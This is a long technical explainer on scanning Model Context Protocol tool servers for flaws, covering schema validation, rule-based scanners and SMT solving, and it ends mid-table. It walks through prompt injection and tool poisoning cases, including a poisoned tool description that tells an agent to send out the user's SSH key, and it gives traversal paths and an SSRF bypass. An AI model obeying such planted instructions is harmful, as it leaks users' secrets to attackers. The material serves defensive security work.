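# Scanning AI tool servers for security flaws: schema checks, rules, classifiers, code analysis and formal proof

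## What a tool server is, what can be wrong with it, and what a scanner can claim

A tool server is a program that offers functions, called tools, to an AI agent. An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step and acts on other software. A tool might read a file, query a database or fetch a web page. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

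An agent can do whatever its tools can do, including things the tools' authors never intended. Security scanners try to find such problems before anyone relies on the server. Some check the published interface against rules or analyze it with a program that solves logical formulas. Others search text for signs of danger, use a trained classifier, trace data through the server's code, or try to prove that the code is correct. The meaning of a warning or a clean result therefore depends on which scanner produced it.

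### How an agent calls a tool

The user runs a host application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and a client inside the host manages the connection to each server. *Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes a tool call in three steps.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool list. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out in JSON Schema (a standard notation for the shape of data) what arguments the tool accepts.
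2. The model reads the user's request together with the tool list, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments. The server runs the code behind the tool, the handler, and the client passes the result back to the model.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is dated 2026-07-28, and the MCP roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. The current version dropped the opening handshake and sessions, so each request is now independent of the others. Older accounts of MCP are out of date on this. For example, *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security problems, describes a connection that begins with a handshake.

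In the second step the model works from the tool list and never sees the handler, as Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The list often lacks detail. In their sample of 1,856 tools from 100 open-source servers, about 65 percent of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7 percent mentioned any security restriction.

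The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and control access, and it recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. It leaves it to the people who write servers and hosts to implement these measures. Nothing in the exchange of messages checks that a server does so, or that a tool's description matches its code.

### Honest servers with flaws, and malicious servers

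A tool server can be unsafe because its author made an honest mistake that lets someone else misuse the tool. It can also be unsafe because its author is an attacker who built it to harm whoever connects to it. Shi and colleagues study servers with honest mistakes, which do their intended job but mishandle the arguments they receive. Gaire and colleagues attribute malicious servers to developers who publish deceptive servers and to supply-chain attackers who tamper with installers or slip harmful changes into updates.

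To exploit an honest server, an attacker needs a way to choose the arguments. The typical way is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the model mistakes the text for an instruction. The attacker may also be able to bypass the model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, treats an MCP server exposed by a website as an ordinary web API, which accepts requests from any client that can send them. The handler can therefore receive arguments that a careful model would never write.

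A malicious author can put harmful content in the handler, the description or both, and may have studied the scanners. An honest programmer who forgets a check doesn't hide the gap, but a malicious author can disguise it, or publish a harmless version first and change it after the scan.

Four kinds of flaw will come up throughout, and the first three are much older than MCP.

- Path traversal happens when a caller supplies a file path that leads out of the folder to which the program was meant to confine itself, usually by way of `..`, the notation for a parent folder. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as the improper limitation of a pathname to a restricted directory.
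- Command injection happens when a handler builds an operating-system command out of an argument, and part of the argument takes effect as a command or an option of its own. The attacker's command then runs with whatever rights the server process has.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF) happens when a server fetches an address that came from outside without, in MITRE's definition, sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. The attacker thereby reaches things that only the server can reach, such as pages on an internal network or the address from which a cloud machine obtains its credentials.
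- Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or schema. The model may obey them while it uses other, legitimate tools, so the poisoned tool itself need never run.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning with the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also took a text argument named `sidenote`. Its description contained instructions for the model to read Cursor's configuration file and the user's private SSH key (the file that proves the user's identity to other machines), and to pass their contents in that argument. When the company tried this on Cursor, the agent followed the instructions, and the confirmation window did not show the user the full arguments. The handler had a single line of code, which returned the sum, so someone who audited only the code would have found nothing wrong.

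Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested the attack more widely, with 1,348 cases built around 353 real tools from 45 servers. Across 20 model configurations, it succeeded in an average of 36.5 percent of valid responses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so this figure doesn't show how current models behave. The finding about wording may hold for longer. When the team moved harmful instructions from older injection benchmarks into tool descriptions, almost none of them worked. They attribute this to the older texts containing only a harmful action, whereas an effective poisoned description also includes a condition that triggers the action and a plausible reason for it.

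For the three older flaws, public records give a rough idea of frequency. Shi and colleagues gathered 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from reports up to February 2026 and counted 27 command injections, 9 path traversals and 3 cases of SSRF. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) uses a narrower set from the CVE register, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Of its 24 entries, which cover clients and programming libraries as well as servers, 7 were command injections and 5 were path traversals. The two samples are small, draw on much the same public reports, and reflect what researchers happened to look for and disclose. Tool poisoning appears in neither count, but this doesn't show that it is rare, because He and colleagues treat it as a different class of attack from the software flaws they study.

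### One tool list, two servers

A small example makes the differences between methods easier to see. A server offers one tool, `read_note`, which returns the text of a note from the folder `/srv/notes/`. Its tool list has this single entry:

```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Read a note from the notes folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
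    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The schema requires `path` to be a string and places no other limit on it. Now suppose that two programmers have each written a server with exactly this tool list. The first wrote handler A, which joins the path to the folder and opens the result:

```python
def read_note(path):
    return open(os.path.join("/srv/notes/", path)).read()
```

The second wrote handler B, which works out where the path really leads and refuses anything outside the folder:

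```python
def read_note(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/srv/notes")
    real = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, path))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, real]) != root:
        raise ValueError("outside the notes folder")
    return open(real).read()
```

Both handlers return the right text for `shopping.txt`. For `../../etc/passwd`, handler A opens `/srv/notes/../../etc/passwd`. The two `..` steps lead from the notes folder to the top of the file system, so the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`, its list of user accounts. An absolute path also escapes the notes folder, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part begins with a slash. Handler B raises an error in both cases.

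An attacker could exploit handler A by sharing a note with the user that contains a line asking the reader to open a certain path for further details. If the user then asks the agent for a summary, the model could mistake the line for an instruction and call `read_note` with the attacker's path, which would bring the contents of a private key into the model's context. The path traversal is complete at that point, but the agent would need a second tool that can send data out to get the key to the attacker. The full theft is therefore a tool chain (a harmful sequence of calls, none of which does the whole damage alone).

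Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git, mcp-server-git, had a flaw much like handler A's. Its operator could restrict it to one repository. According to He and colleagues, versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly check the `repo_path` argument against this restriction, so a value such as `../another-repo/.git` could reach another repository. The repaired version validates the path before carrying out the operation, much as handler B does.

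Handler B is also easy to get wrong. The Filesystem server, one of MCP's own reference servers, had a folder check, but its maintainers had to close two gaps in it in July 2025. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an advisory in an open vulnerability database, concerns paths that merely began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path. In the notes example, a test for the prefix `/srv/notes` would also let through `/srv/notes-private/salaries.txt`. The `commonpath` function in handler B avoids this because it compares whole folder names. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) concerns symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside an allowed folder could lead to a target outside it. Handler B therefore calls `realpath`, which follows every link, before comparing paths.

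Even then, anyone who can write to the folder could swap in a link during the brief interval between handler B's check and its opening of the file. The rest of the example assumes that nobody changes the folder while a call is running. Under that assumption, handler A is flawed and handler B is not.

### What a scanner can read

There are four things that a scanner might examine, and they differ in how much they reveal about `read_note`.

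The client's configuration file lists the servers that a host will start or contact, with a start command or a web address for each. It often contains secrets too. Invariant Labs notes that Cursor's file, `mcp.json`, typically stores credentials for other servers. A scanner can find exposed keys or a suspicious start command in the file. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a distributed configuration file contains a start command that steals the user's SSH key. For the notes server, the file shows only that it exists and how it starts, which is the same for A and B.

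The tool list is the natural place to look for tool poisoning because it contains the same text that the model will read. But if the server runs on the user's own machine, the scanner has to start the program to get the list, and a scanner that does this outside an isolated environment runs untrusted code before checking it. The list may also be incomplete. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, and PortSwigger warns that some servers hide a tool from certain users without stopping them from calling it.

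A scanner can tell A from B by reading their source code, without running either. It can see that handler A passes the argument to `open` with no check in between. But the operator of a remote server need not publish its code, and may run something different from what is in a public repository. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which reports live tests of 414 servers on the public internet, argues more broadly that source code and registry entries cannot reveal how a deployed server enforces access control or what settings its operator chose. Those settings can determine how much a flaw matters. An attacker who escapes the folder gains very little if handler A runs in a container that holds only notes, but can obtain private keys if it runs on a developer's laptop.

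With a running server, the scanner can try an attack. It calls `read_note` with `../../etc/passwd` and checks the response. Handler A returns the account list, which shows that it is vulnerable. Handler B returns an error, but an error alone doesn't show that a handler is safe. Handler A would also return one if the server ran on Windows, where no such file exists, or if the operating system denied access to the file. The scanner learns only about the calls it made, on the machine where it made them.

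The two servers have the same tool list, and we can assume they have the same configuration file. Any method that reads only those will treat A and B alike. If it warns about path traversal, it raises a false alarm about B, and if it doesn't, it misses the flaw in A. A better model or rule cannot change this, because the information is not in the input. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which estimates a tool's risk from its name, description and schema. They present the estimate as a conservative warning signal, not proof that the tool is vulnerable.

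In the poisoned adding tool, by contrast, the attack is in the tool list, so an analysis of the handler alone would find nothing.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A finding is a scanner warning that nobody has yet verified. It becomes a confirmed finding once someone has run the server and reproduced the harmful effect. To judge a scanner as a whole, evaluators run it on items they already know to be flawed or not flawed and sort the results into four groups. The invented counts below describe a scanner that has examined 1,000 tools, 50 of them flawed.

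| | Scanner warns | Scanner is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tools | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless tools | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of flaws that the scanner finds, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

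A reader who sees only "80 percent recall, 10 percent false positives" would probably not guess that seven warnings in ten are wrong. The reason is that harmless tools are so much more numerous. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of tools that are flawed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 5 percent, the formula gives the 30 percent precision shown in the table. On a test set in which half the tools are flawed, the same scanner's precision rises to 89 percent. Benchmarks often contain a far larger share of flawed items than a registry of real servers does, so precision measured on one does not carry over to the other.

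Of the 865 tools that passed the scan, 10 are flawed, or about 1.2 percent. Before the scan, a given tool had a 5 percent chance of being flawed, so a clean result from this scanner reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Recall is the hardest of these numbers to obtain outside a laboratory. Evaluators can work out precision by checking 135 warnings by hand, but recall requires knowing how many flaws exist, including those no one has found. They therefore measure recall on flaws they planted or that were already disclosed, and both kinds may be easier to find than the rest.

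Soundness is stricter than high recall. An analysis is sound if, within a stated model of how programs behave, it never reports that a flaw is absent when it is present. For a sound analysis, the table cell that holds 10 has to be zero for every program the model covers, not just for those in a test set. A scanner that flags every tool is sound but useless, so the difficulty is to be sound while keeping false alarms few enough that people still read the warnings. Soundness also holds only within the stated model. An analysis whose model leaves out symbolic links could be sound within that model and still pass a server with the gap that OSV recorded.

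### What a single verdict covers

A scanner's verdict always concerns one property of one artefact. A scanner can sometimes establish that a particular version of a handler cannot open a file outside `/srv/notes/`, but it cannot establish that a server is safe. The file-access verdict would be correct for Handler B even if its author had added a poisoned description to the tool list, but it would not protect a user whose agent read that description.

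The property to check also depends on what the tool is meant to do. Opening any file on the machine is a flaw in `read_note`, because its author meant to confine it to the notes folder, but it may be intended behavior in a general file browser. Handler A's code only hints at that boundary through a folder name, so either a person tells the scanner what the tool is supposed to do or the scanner guesses. When people call a finding a false alarm, they are sometimes disagreeing with that guess.

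One example is enough to show that a flaw exists, such as a call with `../../etc/passwd` that returns the account list, and finding it doesn't require understanding the rest of the program. The claim that no flaw exists covers every possible argument, every state of the file system and every route through the code, so no number of refused calls can prove it. For handler B, one can argue from the code that the only line that opens a file comes after the check, and that the check stops every path that leads outside the folder. This reasoning covers all possible arguments, though it relies on `realpath` working as documented and on nobody changing the folder during a call.

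Finding a check in the code is weaker evidence than such an argument. Shi and colleagues describe a case of SSRF in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into formatted text. Its tool originally tested only that the address was not empty. A contributor then added a filter, taken from another project, that accepted ordinary web addresses and rejected private network addresses. A user later pointed out that the filter could be bypassed in the same ways as in the original project. Shen and colleagues describe a general way to bypass such filters, using a domain name that leads to a harmless address when the program checks it and to an internal one when the program fetches the page. Of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable.

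There is also a mathematical limit on code analysis. No analyser can always finish and correctly determine, for every handler, whether a caller can read a file outside `/srv/notes/`. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program P that touches no files ever finishes. We would write a handler that runs P to its end and then does what handler A does. This handler leaks files if P finishes and leaks nothing if P runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P finishes, so such an analyser cannot exist.

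Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. An analyser of general code will therefore, on some programs, miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or give no answer, either because it never finishes or because it reports that it does not know. Its designers can choose which of these failures to accept. A sound analyser misses no flaws but sometimes raises false alarms or gives no answer, whereas a scanner that reports only flaws it has reproduced avoids false alarms but will miss some flaws.

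Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open how many ordinary programs a good method can handle. Handlers A and B are a few lines long and contain no loops, so a competent analyser can be right about both. The theorem also may not apply to programs written in a language that forbids unbounded loops, and it does not apply to questions about a program's text. A search can always determine whether a source file contains a call to `open`, but the theorem does apply to the question of whether an attacker can make that call open a private key.

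## Schema validation: is the tool's interface well formed and tightly specified?

"Schema validation" can mean three checks on a tool server. A conformance check tests whether the input schema is valid JSON Schema and follows MCP's rules. A constraint check examines how tightly the schema limits arguments, for example whether an argument can be any string or only a short file name. An enforcement check tests whether the server rejects calls that break the schema.

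A scanner can check conformance and constraint from the tool list alone. To check enforcement, it has to read the server's code or call the tool, because a strict schema looks the same in the tool list whether or not the server enforces it.

### What a schema accepts

JSON Schema permits anything a schema does not rule out. The empty schema `{}` accepts any value, and `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object with any properties, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that made JSON Schema 2020-12 the default. Naming some arguments under `properties` doesn't forbid others unless the author also adds `"additionalProperties": false`. The schema of `read_note` lacks that setting, so it accepts a call with a `path` and an invented second argument. This does no harm here, because both handlers use only the path. But if a handler copies all its arguments into a database record, a caller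 could set fields the author never meant to expose.

Many keywords apply to only one type of value. For example, `pattern` and `maxLength` restrict only strings. If the author forgets `"type": "string"`, even a strict pattern lets through the list `["../../etc/passwd"]`. A JavaScript handler that appends this list to the text `/srv/notes/` gets `/srv/notes/../../etc/passwd`, because JavaScript converts a list with one string into that string.

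The `pattern` keyword contains a regular expression, a notation for describing text. The expression is not anchored, so a string passes if any part of it matches. For example, `[a-z]+` means one or more lowercase letters, and it accepts `../../etc/passwd` because that string contains `etc`. A schema author who wants to allow only lowercase letters has to make the expression cover the whole string by adding `^` for the start and `$` for the end.

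| `pattern` | `shopping.txt` | `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[a-z]+` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `[a-z]+$` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `^(?!.*\.\.)` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `^[a-z]+\.txt$` | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Anchoring only the end of the expression doesn't help, because the attacker's path also ends in letters. The expression `^(?!.*\.\.)` rejects text with two dots in a row but still accepts an absolute path, which is enough to get out of the notes folder through handler A. Only `^[a-z]+\.txt$` defines the allowed form of a note's name and rejects everything else.

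By default, validators following the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema don't check whether a value marked `"format": "uri"` is a URI. Even a validator that does check will accept `http://169.254.169.254/`, a common address for fetching cloud credentials, because it is a valid URI.

### Conformance: most published schemas are valid

The Model Context Protocol specification requires each tool's input schema to be a valid JSON Schema object. Since July 2026, it has allowed these schemas to use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). A valid schema can still fail in practice. Model Context Protocol warns that older clients may be unable to validate schemas with keywords beyond `type`, `properties` and `required`. research-hub's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, which tried six schemas on 24 models, found that Anthropic's API rejected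 one for using `oneOf`, which requires input to match exactly one of several alternatives, at the top level.

A malicious server can also use a schema to attack the program that validates it. The keyword `$ref` can point to another schema at a web address, so a scanner that fetched such addresses automatically would be vulnerable to SSRF, sending requests wherever the attacker chose. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids automatic fetching from the network and recommends rejecting a schema whose external reference is unresolved. It also recommends limiting depth or validation time, since deeply nested combinations of conditions can tie up a validator.

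Among servers that run, malformed schemas seem to be rare. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 packages at random from one part of the official registry and tried to start each once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 completed the opening handshake. Those servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal schema error such as a missing schema or an invalid type. All 195 used protocol versions from before July 2026, so the result may not hold for schemas that use the newly allowed keywords.

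Developers do make such mistakes. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 16 reported issues with incorrectly declared or registered tools, some of them in the structure of the schema. Developers may fix these early, because a tool that doesn't register doesn't work. But a conformance check does little to help someone choose among published servers. The notes server passes with either handler. Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool also passes, because a description can be any text and an extra string argument is valid.

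A long list of passed checks may include few that concern security. MCPLint is a scanner that connects to running servers, and the guide to its code, *CLAUDE.md*, lists 56 validation rules. They include 15 on protocol messages, 5 on schemas, 5 on tools, 15 on security and 10 on edge cases such as null bytes and very deep nesting. A server could pass most of these rules without being tested with a path that leads out of its folder.

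### Constraint: what scanners report about loose schemas

munio's *Scan Layers*, the documentation of a scanner with several layers of analysis, describes two groups of checks on schemas. The basic ones report missing types, missing descriptions, and strings or numbers without limits. The others combine the schema with the argument's apparent purpose, which munio infers mainly from its name. They report:

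- a path argument without a pattern that rejects traversal
- a web address with neither a format nor a restrictive pattern
- a command argument without an `enum`, the keyword for a fixed list of allowed values
- an array without a maximum length
- a schema that allows additional properties
- a pattern that is unanchored or too broad, such as `[a-z]+`.

These checks take little computation and need no access to the code, and some of the mistakes they find are easy to overlook. But munio's rule for web addresses accepts a `format`, which still allows internal addresses. A rule that depends on an argument's name could also miss the `path` argument if the author had named it `note`.

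munio gives its basic schema findings a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7 and most of the purpose-based ones 0.75 to 0.95. Since these checks never read the handler, a user shouldn't take 0.95 as the chance that an attacker can exploit the tool. It can at most express confidence that the interface has the described gap.

Many tools have such gaps for good reason. One of the specification's examples, `execute_sql`, accepts any string as its database query. A pattern strict enough to exclude every harmful query would also exclude many useful ones. The tool's author has to limit the damage in other ways, such as giving the server a database account that can only read certain tables.

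### Guidance that only the model reads

A schema can also contain descriptions of its arguments, which guide the model but which a validator ignores. Shi and colleagues found that 77 percent of their 1,856 tools had argument descriptions that stated some operational constraint, such as the expected form of the input. Fewer than 2 percent had any that mentioned security. In Markdownify, the server with the SSRF flaw, the schema required `url` to be a string and described it as the "URL of the webpage to convert".

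They then tested whether better guidance would prevent attacks. They used the 53 vulnerabilities they had collected to build 792 attack prompts against 130 tools, and gave the prompts to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their risk-estimating system, SpellSmith, adds text to the tool's description about the sensitive operation, the risky arguments, the likely type of flaw and the calls that the model should refuse. In a separate step, the model reviews a planned call before sending it. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

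| Text added to the description | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as SpellSmith's own, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model suspicious rather than from identifying the flaw correctly. Review alone helped more than the best description alone. The attack rates don't show how often a more suspicious model would refuse legitimate calls, and newer models may respond differently.

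None of this changes the handler. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence only the model's input, so their results don't cover attackers who call the server directly. Adding a stern warning about paths to handler A's description might lead fewer models to make the harmful call, but the handler would still allow path traversal.

### Enforcement: what the server rejects

Under the specification, a server that rejects an invalid value should report the error in the tool's result so that the model can correct the call. Whether the server rejects such values at all depends largely on the software development kit (SDK), the library used to build it. According to research-hub, neither the Python nor the TypeScript SDK faithfully validates tool inputs against JSON Schema 2020-12 by default, so server authors have to add a suitable validator. An author who relies on the defaults may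 get less protection than the schema suggests.

The model can't replace the validator. Most models in the research-hub test filled in most of the schemas correctly, but when the tester told models to violate a schema, one hosting service passed on the invalid arguments. Prompt injection can also lead a model to send invalid arguments.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes an experiment with hotel records. In one configuration, the tool's schema has no `hotel_id` argument, so a client that follows the schema cannot request another hotel's data. The server also refuses any call that includes `hotel_id`. Without this enforcement, omitting the argument from the schema would only discourage such requests.

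SDKs also leave out parts of the protocol, and servers built on them can inherit the gaps. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compares the official SDKs for ten programming languages with 275 clauses of a 2025 version of the specification, only 59 of which are unconditional requirements. The paper's tool uses a common format to list each SDK's functions, its calls and the conditions that trigger them. For each clause, a language model searches this list, reads the relevant code and judges whether the SDK implements the clause. If its confidence is too low, it searches again with different terms and finally searches all the code. The tool then assesses whether an omission would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message.

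The tool reported 1,270 omissions among the 2,750 combinations of clause and SDK, ranging from 80 in the Go SDK to more than 200 in the PHP SDK. About a fifth involved unconditional requirements. Human reviewers checked a sample from each SDK and found that precision averaged 86 percent and recall 87 percent, although precision for Python was only 65 percent. The tool rated all but five of the omissions as exploitable, so the total is better read as a count of missing features than of vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, of which maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority.

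Some of the omissions clearly matter. The Python SDK's client attached an access token to its requests without checking that the right authorization server had issued it, so a token meant for one server could reach another. The SDK also did not notify clients when a server's tool list changed. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that this lets a malicious server add harmful instructions to its tool descriptions unnoticed, but a malicious author could suppress the notification even if the SDK normally sent it. It is safer for the client to compare the tool list with an earlier copy, and MCPLint has a fingerprinting function for this purpose.

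Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) required stronger evidence in *MCPGuard*. They looked for rules that the Python and TypeScript SDKs fail to enforce and, where a rule limited a field's value, fed an invalid value to the real code. For example, the Python SDK accepted 1001 in a field that the protocol limits to numbers between 0 and 1. They confirmed 32 gaps across the two SDKs. Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite, which missed all of these gaps mainly because it sends well-formed messages.

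Closer examination confirmed only 5 of the 39 omissions that a language model had flagged from rules and code. The model was given only part of the code, so the missing check could be elsewhere. The two studies used different tools and SDK versions, but the low confirmation rate is a reason for caution about Yang and colleagues' larger count.

The gaps that Sun and colleagues confirmed concern MCP's own messages, not the arguments of tools such as `read_note`. They also found that servers can make up for an SDK's omissions. All 32 public servers they contacted accepted malformed web addresses in descriptive fields, but 15 of the 21 servers that supported a request for data rejected it when it contained a malformed identifier.

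### The notes server and the first line of defence

The schema of `read_note` is valid, so it passes a conformance check. Under munio's published rules, it should still trigger a path traversal warning, because `path` has no pattern that rejects traversal. The warning is the same for handlers A and B, as any verdict based only on the tool list would be. It correctly describes the schema of both servers, but handler B does not let an attacker read files outside the folder.

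The warning is arguably useful even for B, because a loose schema removes a first line of defence. Among the 24 MCP vulnerabilities in their study, He and colleagues attribute 18 to insufficient input validation. In one of those 18, Anthropic's Git server passed a value beginning with `--output=` to Git, which treated it as an option. A schema that required the value to begin with a letter or digit would have stopped that attack if the server had enforced it. Enforcing `^[a-z]+\.txt$` would protect handler A against both `../../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd`. It would also give B some protection if a later programmer accidentally removed the folder check.

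But a schema checks only the text of an argument. If `shopping.txt` is a symbolic link to a private key, the filename still matches the strict pattern and handler A opens the key. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), a proposal for attaching usage rules to datasets, deals with a similar limit. It generates the schema and the server's check from the same source, which prevents copying errors between them, but the server still checks every call because some conditions depend on the current state of the data. The warning about `read_note` is therefore useful for hardening the server, but it is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

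Following the advice can even make the scan less accurate. Suppose A's developer adds the strict pattern to the tool list, but the server doesn't enforce it. The warning about path traversal disappears, but an attacker can still read `/etc/passwd`.

A live call can show whether a server enforces its schema. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that tests software with many generated inputs, which keeps its calls within the schema so that they reach the handler. A test of enforcement has to break the schema on purpose. For the notes server, `../notes/shopping.txt` is a harmless choice because it violates the strict pattern but leads back to an ordinary note, which both handlers would return. If the note comes back, the server isn't enforcing its schema. If an error comes back, the tester still has to check that the server produced it. Sun and colleagues point out that the client's own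 SDK may have blocked the call before sending it.

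## SMT solving over schemas: what a proof about the interface proves

A scanner can easily detect that a schema has no pattern. Checking whether an existing pattern excludes every dangerous path is harder, because even a short pattern can accept infinitely many strings, and trying known attacks tests only a few of them. An SMT solver can often check all the strings at once, and munio, the layered scanner whose schema rules came up earlier, uses one for this. The resulting proof is about the schema, and applying it to the handler requires further assumptions.

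### How a solver works

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. The theories are the rules for each kind of value, such as whole numbers or strings. Given "x is greater than 3 and less than 5", where x is a whole number, the solver returns "satisfiable" with x = 4 as a witness. If x must instead be greater than 3 and less than 4, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means it has proved that no whole number fits. It can also return "unknown" if it stops without deciding.

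Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft Research presented Z3, a widely used solver, in 2008. *Solving Extended Regular Constraints Symbolically* (Veanes, Bjørner and de Moura, 2009) showed how to use it on regular expressions.

The textbook method turns each regular expression into a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with characters. A string matches if its characters lead from the start to an accepting state. To look for a string that matches two expressions, a program follows both diagrams at once and tracks the pair of states it has reached. There are finitely many pairs, so the search can establish that no such string exists, even though there are infinitely many strings to consider. But the diagrams can become enormous when a query combines or negates several expressions.

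Newer solvers use derivatives to avoid building whole diagrams in advance. The derivative of an expression by a character describes what may follow that character. For example, the derivative of `\.txt` by a dot is `txt`, and its derivative by the letter `a` is an expression that matches nothing. To find a string that matches both R and S, the solver takes the derivative of each and continues with the pair. Negation works in a similar way. *Symbolic Boolean Derivatives for Efficiently Solving Extended Regular Expression Constraints* (Stanford, Veanes and Bjørner, 2020) describes a solver that uses this method on top of Z3. It matched or outperformed the leading solvers of the time, with the clearest gains on combined expressions. *Regex Decision Procedures in Extended RE#* (Varatalu, Veanes and colleagues, 2025) reports a solver that is often orders of magnitude faster. It handles only formulas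 with one unknown string, but a question about a single tool argument has that form.

### Amazon's access policies

Amazon was using solvers to check security rules well before MCP existed. Its cloud customers write access policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny requests. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas and compares them. By then, customers were running it millions of times a day through other Amazon services, mostly without knowing it.

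One of their examples is a folder of university course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova checks whether X allows any request that Y refuses, and the solver proves that it does not. Y does allow many requests that X refuses. For example, someone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant can read the answers under Y, which is surely not what the policy's author wanted.

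Some customers had written their own checks that searched policies for suspicious text, such as a wildcard. Backes and colleagues call such checks helpful but unsound, because they do not fully account for what the statements mean together. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains to a general audience that Zelkova's results cover all possible requests because they rest on proofs, not pattern matching. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, later designed the policy language Cedar to support this kind of analysis.

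Amazon's services decide each request by the same access policy that Zelkova analyzes. If the policy is translated correctly into a formula, a proof about the policy is also a proof about who gets access. A proof about a tool schema supports a weaker conclusion, because the server may publish the schema and then ignore it.

### Four schemas for read_note

Let L be the set of strings that the schema accepts for an argument, and let B be a set of dangerous strings. The solver has to decide whether the two sets have a member in common:

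$$\exists x\;\bigl(x \in L \;\wedge\; x \in B\bigr)$$

For `read_note`, a reasonable choice of B is every string that contains `../` or begins with a slash. Z3 (2026) now includes a translator for regular expressions in Python's notation, which makes the query short:

```python
from z3 import *
from z3.z3regex import regex_to_re

path = String("path")
solver = Solver()
solver.add(InRe(path, regex_to_re(r"^[A-Za-z0-9_./-]+$")))   # L
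solver.add(Or(Contains(path, "../"), PrefixOf("/", path)))   # B
print(solver.check())
```

The table shows the result for four versions of the schema, all of which require `path` to be a string.

| `pattern` | Result | Witness or reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | satisfiable | `../../etc/passwd` |
| `^[A-Za-z0-9_./-]+$` | satisfiable | `../../etc/passwd` |
| `^[a-z0-9_]+(/[a-z0-9_]+)*\.txt$` | unsatisfiable | no accepted string has two dots or begins with a slash |
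| `^(?!.*\.\.)[A-Za-z0-9_./-]+$` | translator refuses; satisfiable once rewritten | `/etc/passwd` |

With no pattern, L contains every string, including every dangerous one. The answer is correct, but finding it doesn't require a solver.

The second pattern excludes spaces, semicolons, quotation marks and everything else that could cause trouble in a command line, but it allows dots and slashes because paths need them. An attacker can therefore write `../`. A rule that only checked whether a pattern was present would pass this schema.

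The third pattern accepts paths such as `work/minutes.txt`. To prove that none of them contains `../`, the solver reads the string one character at a time, tracking how much of `../` it has just matched, and only seven situations can arise.

| Just read | What the pattern allows next | Progress towards `../` |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | a lowercase letter, digit or underscore | none |
| a character of a name | another such character, `/` or `.` | none |
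| `/` | a lowercase letter, digit or underscore | none |
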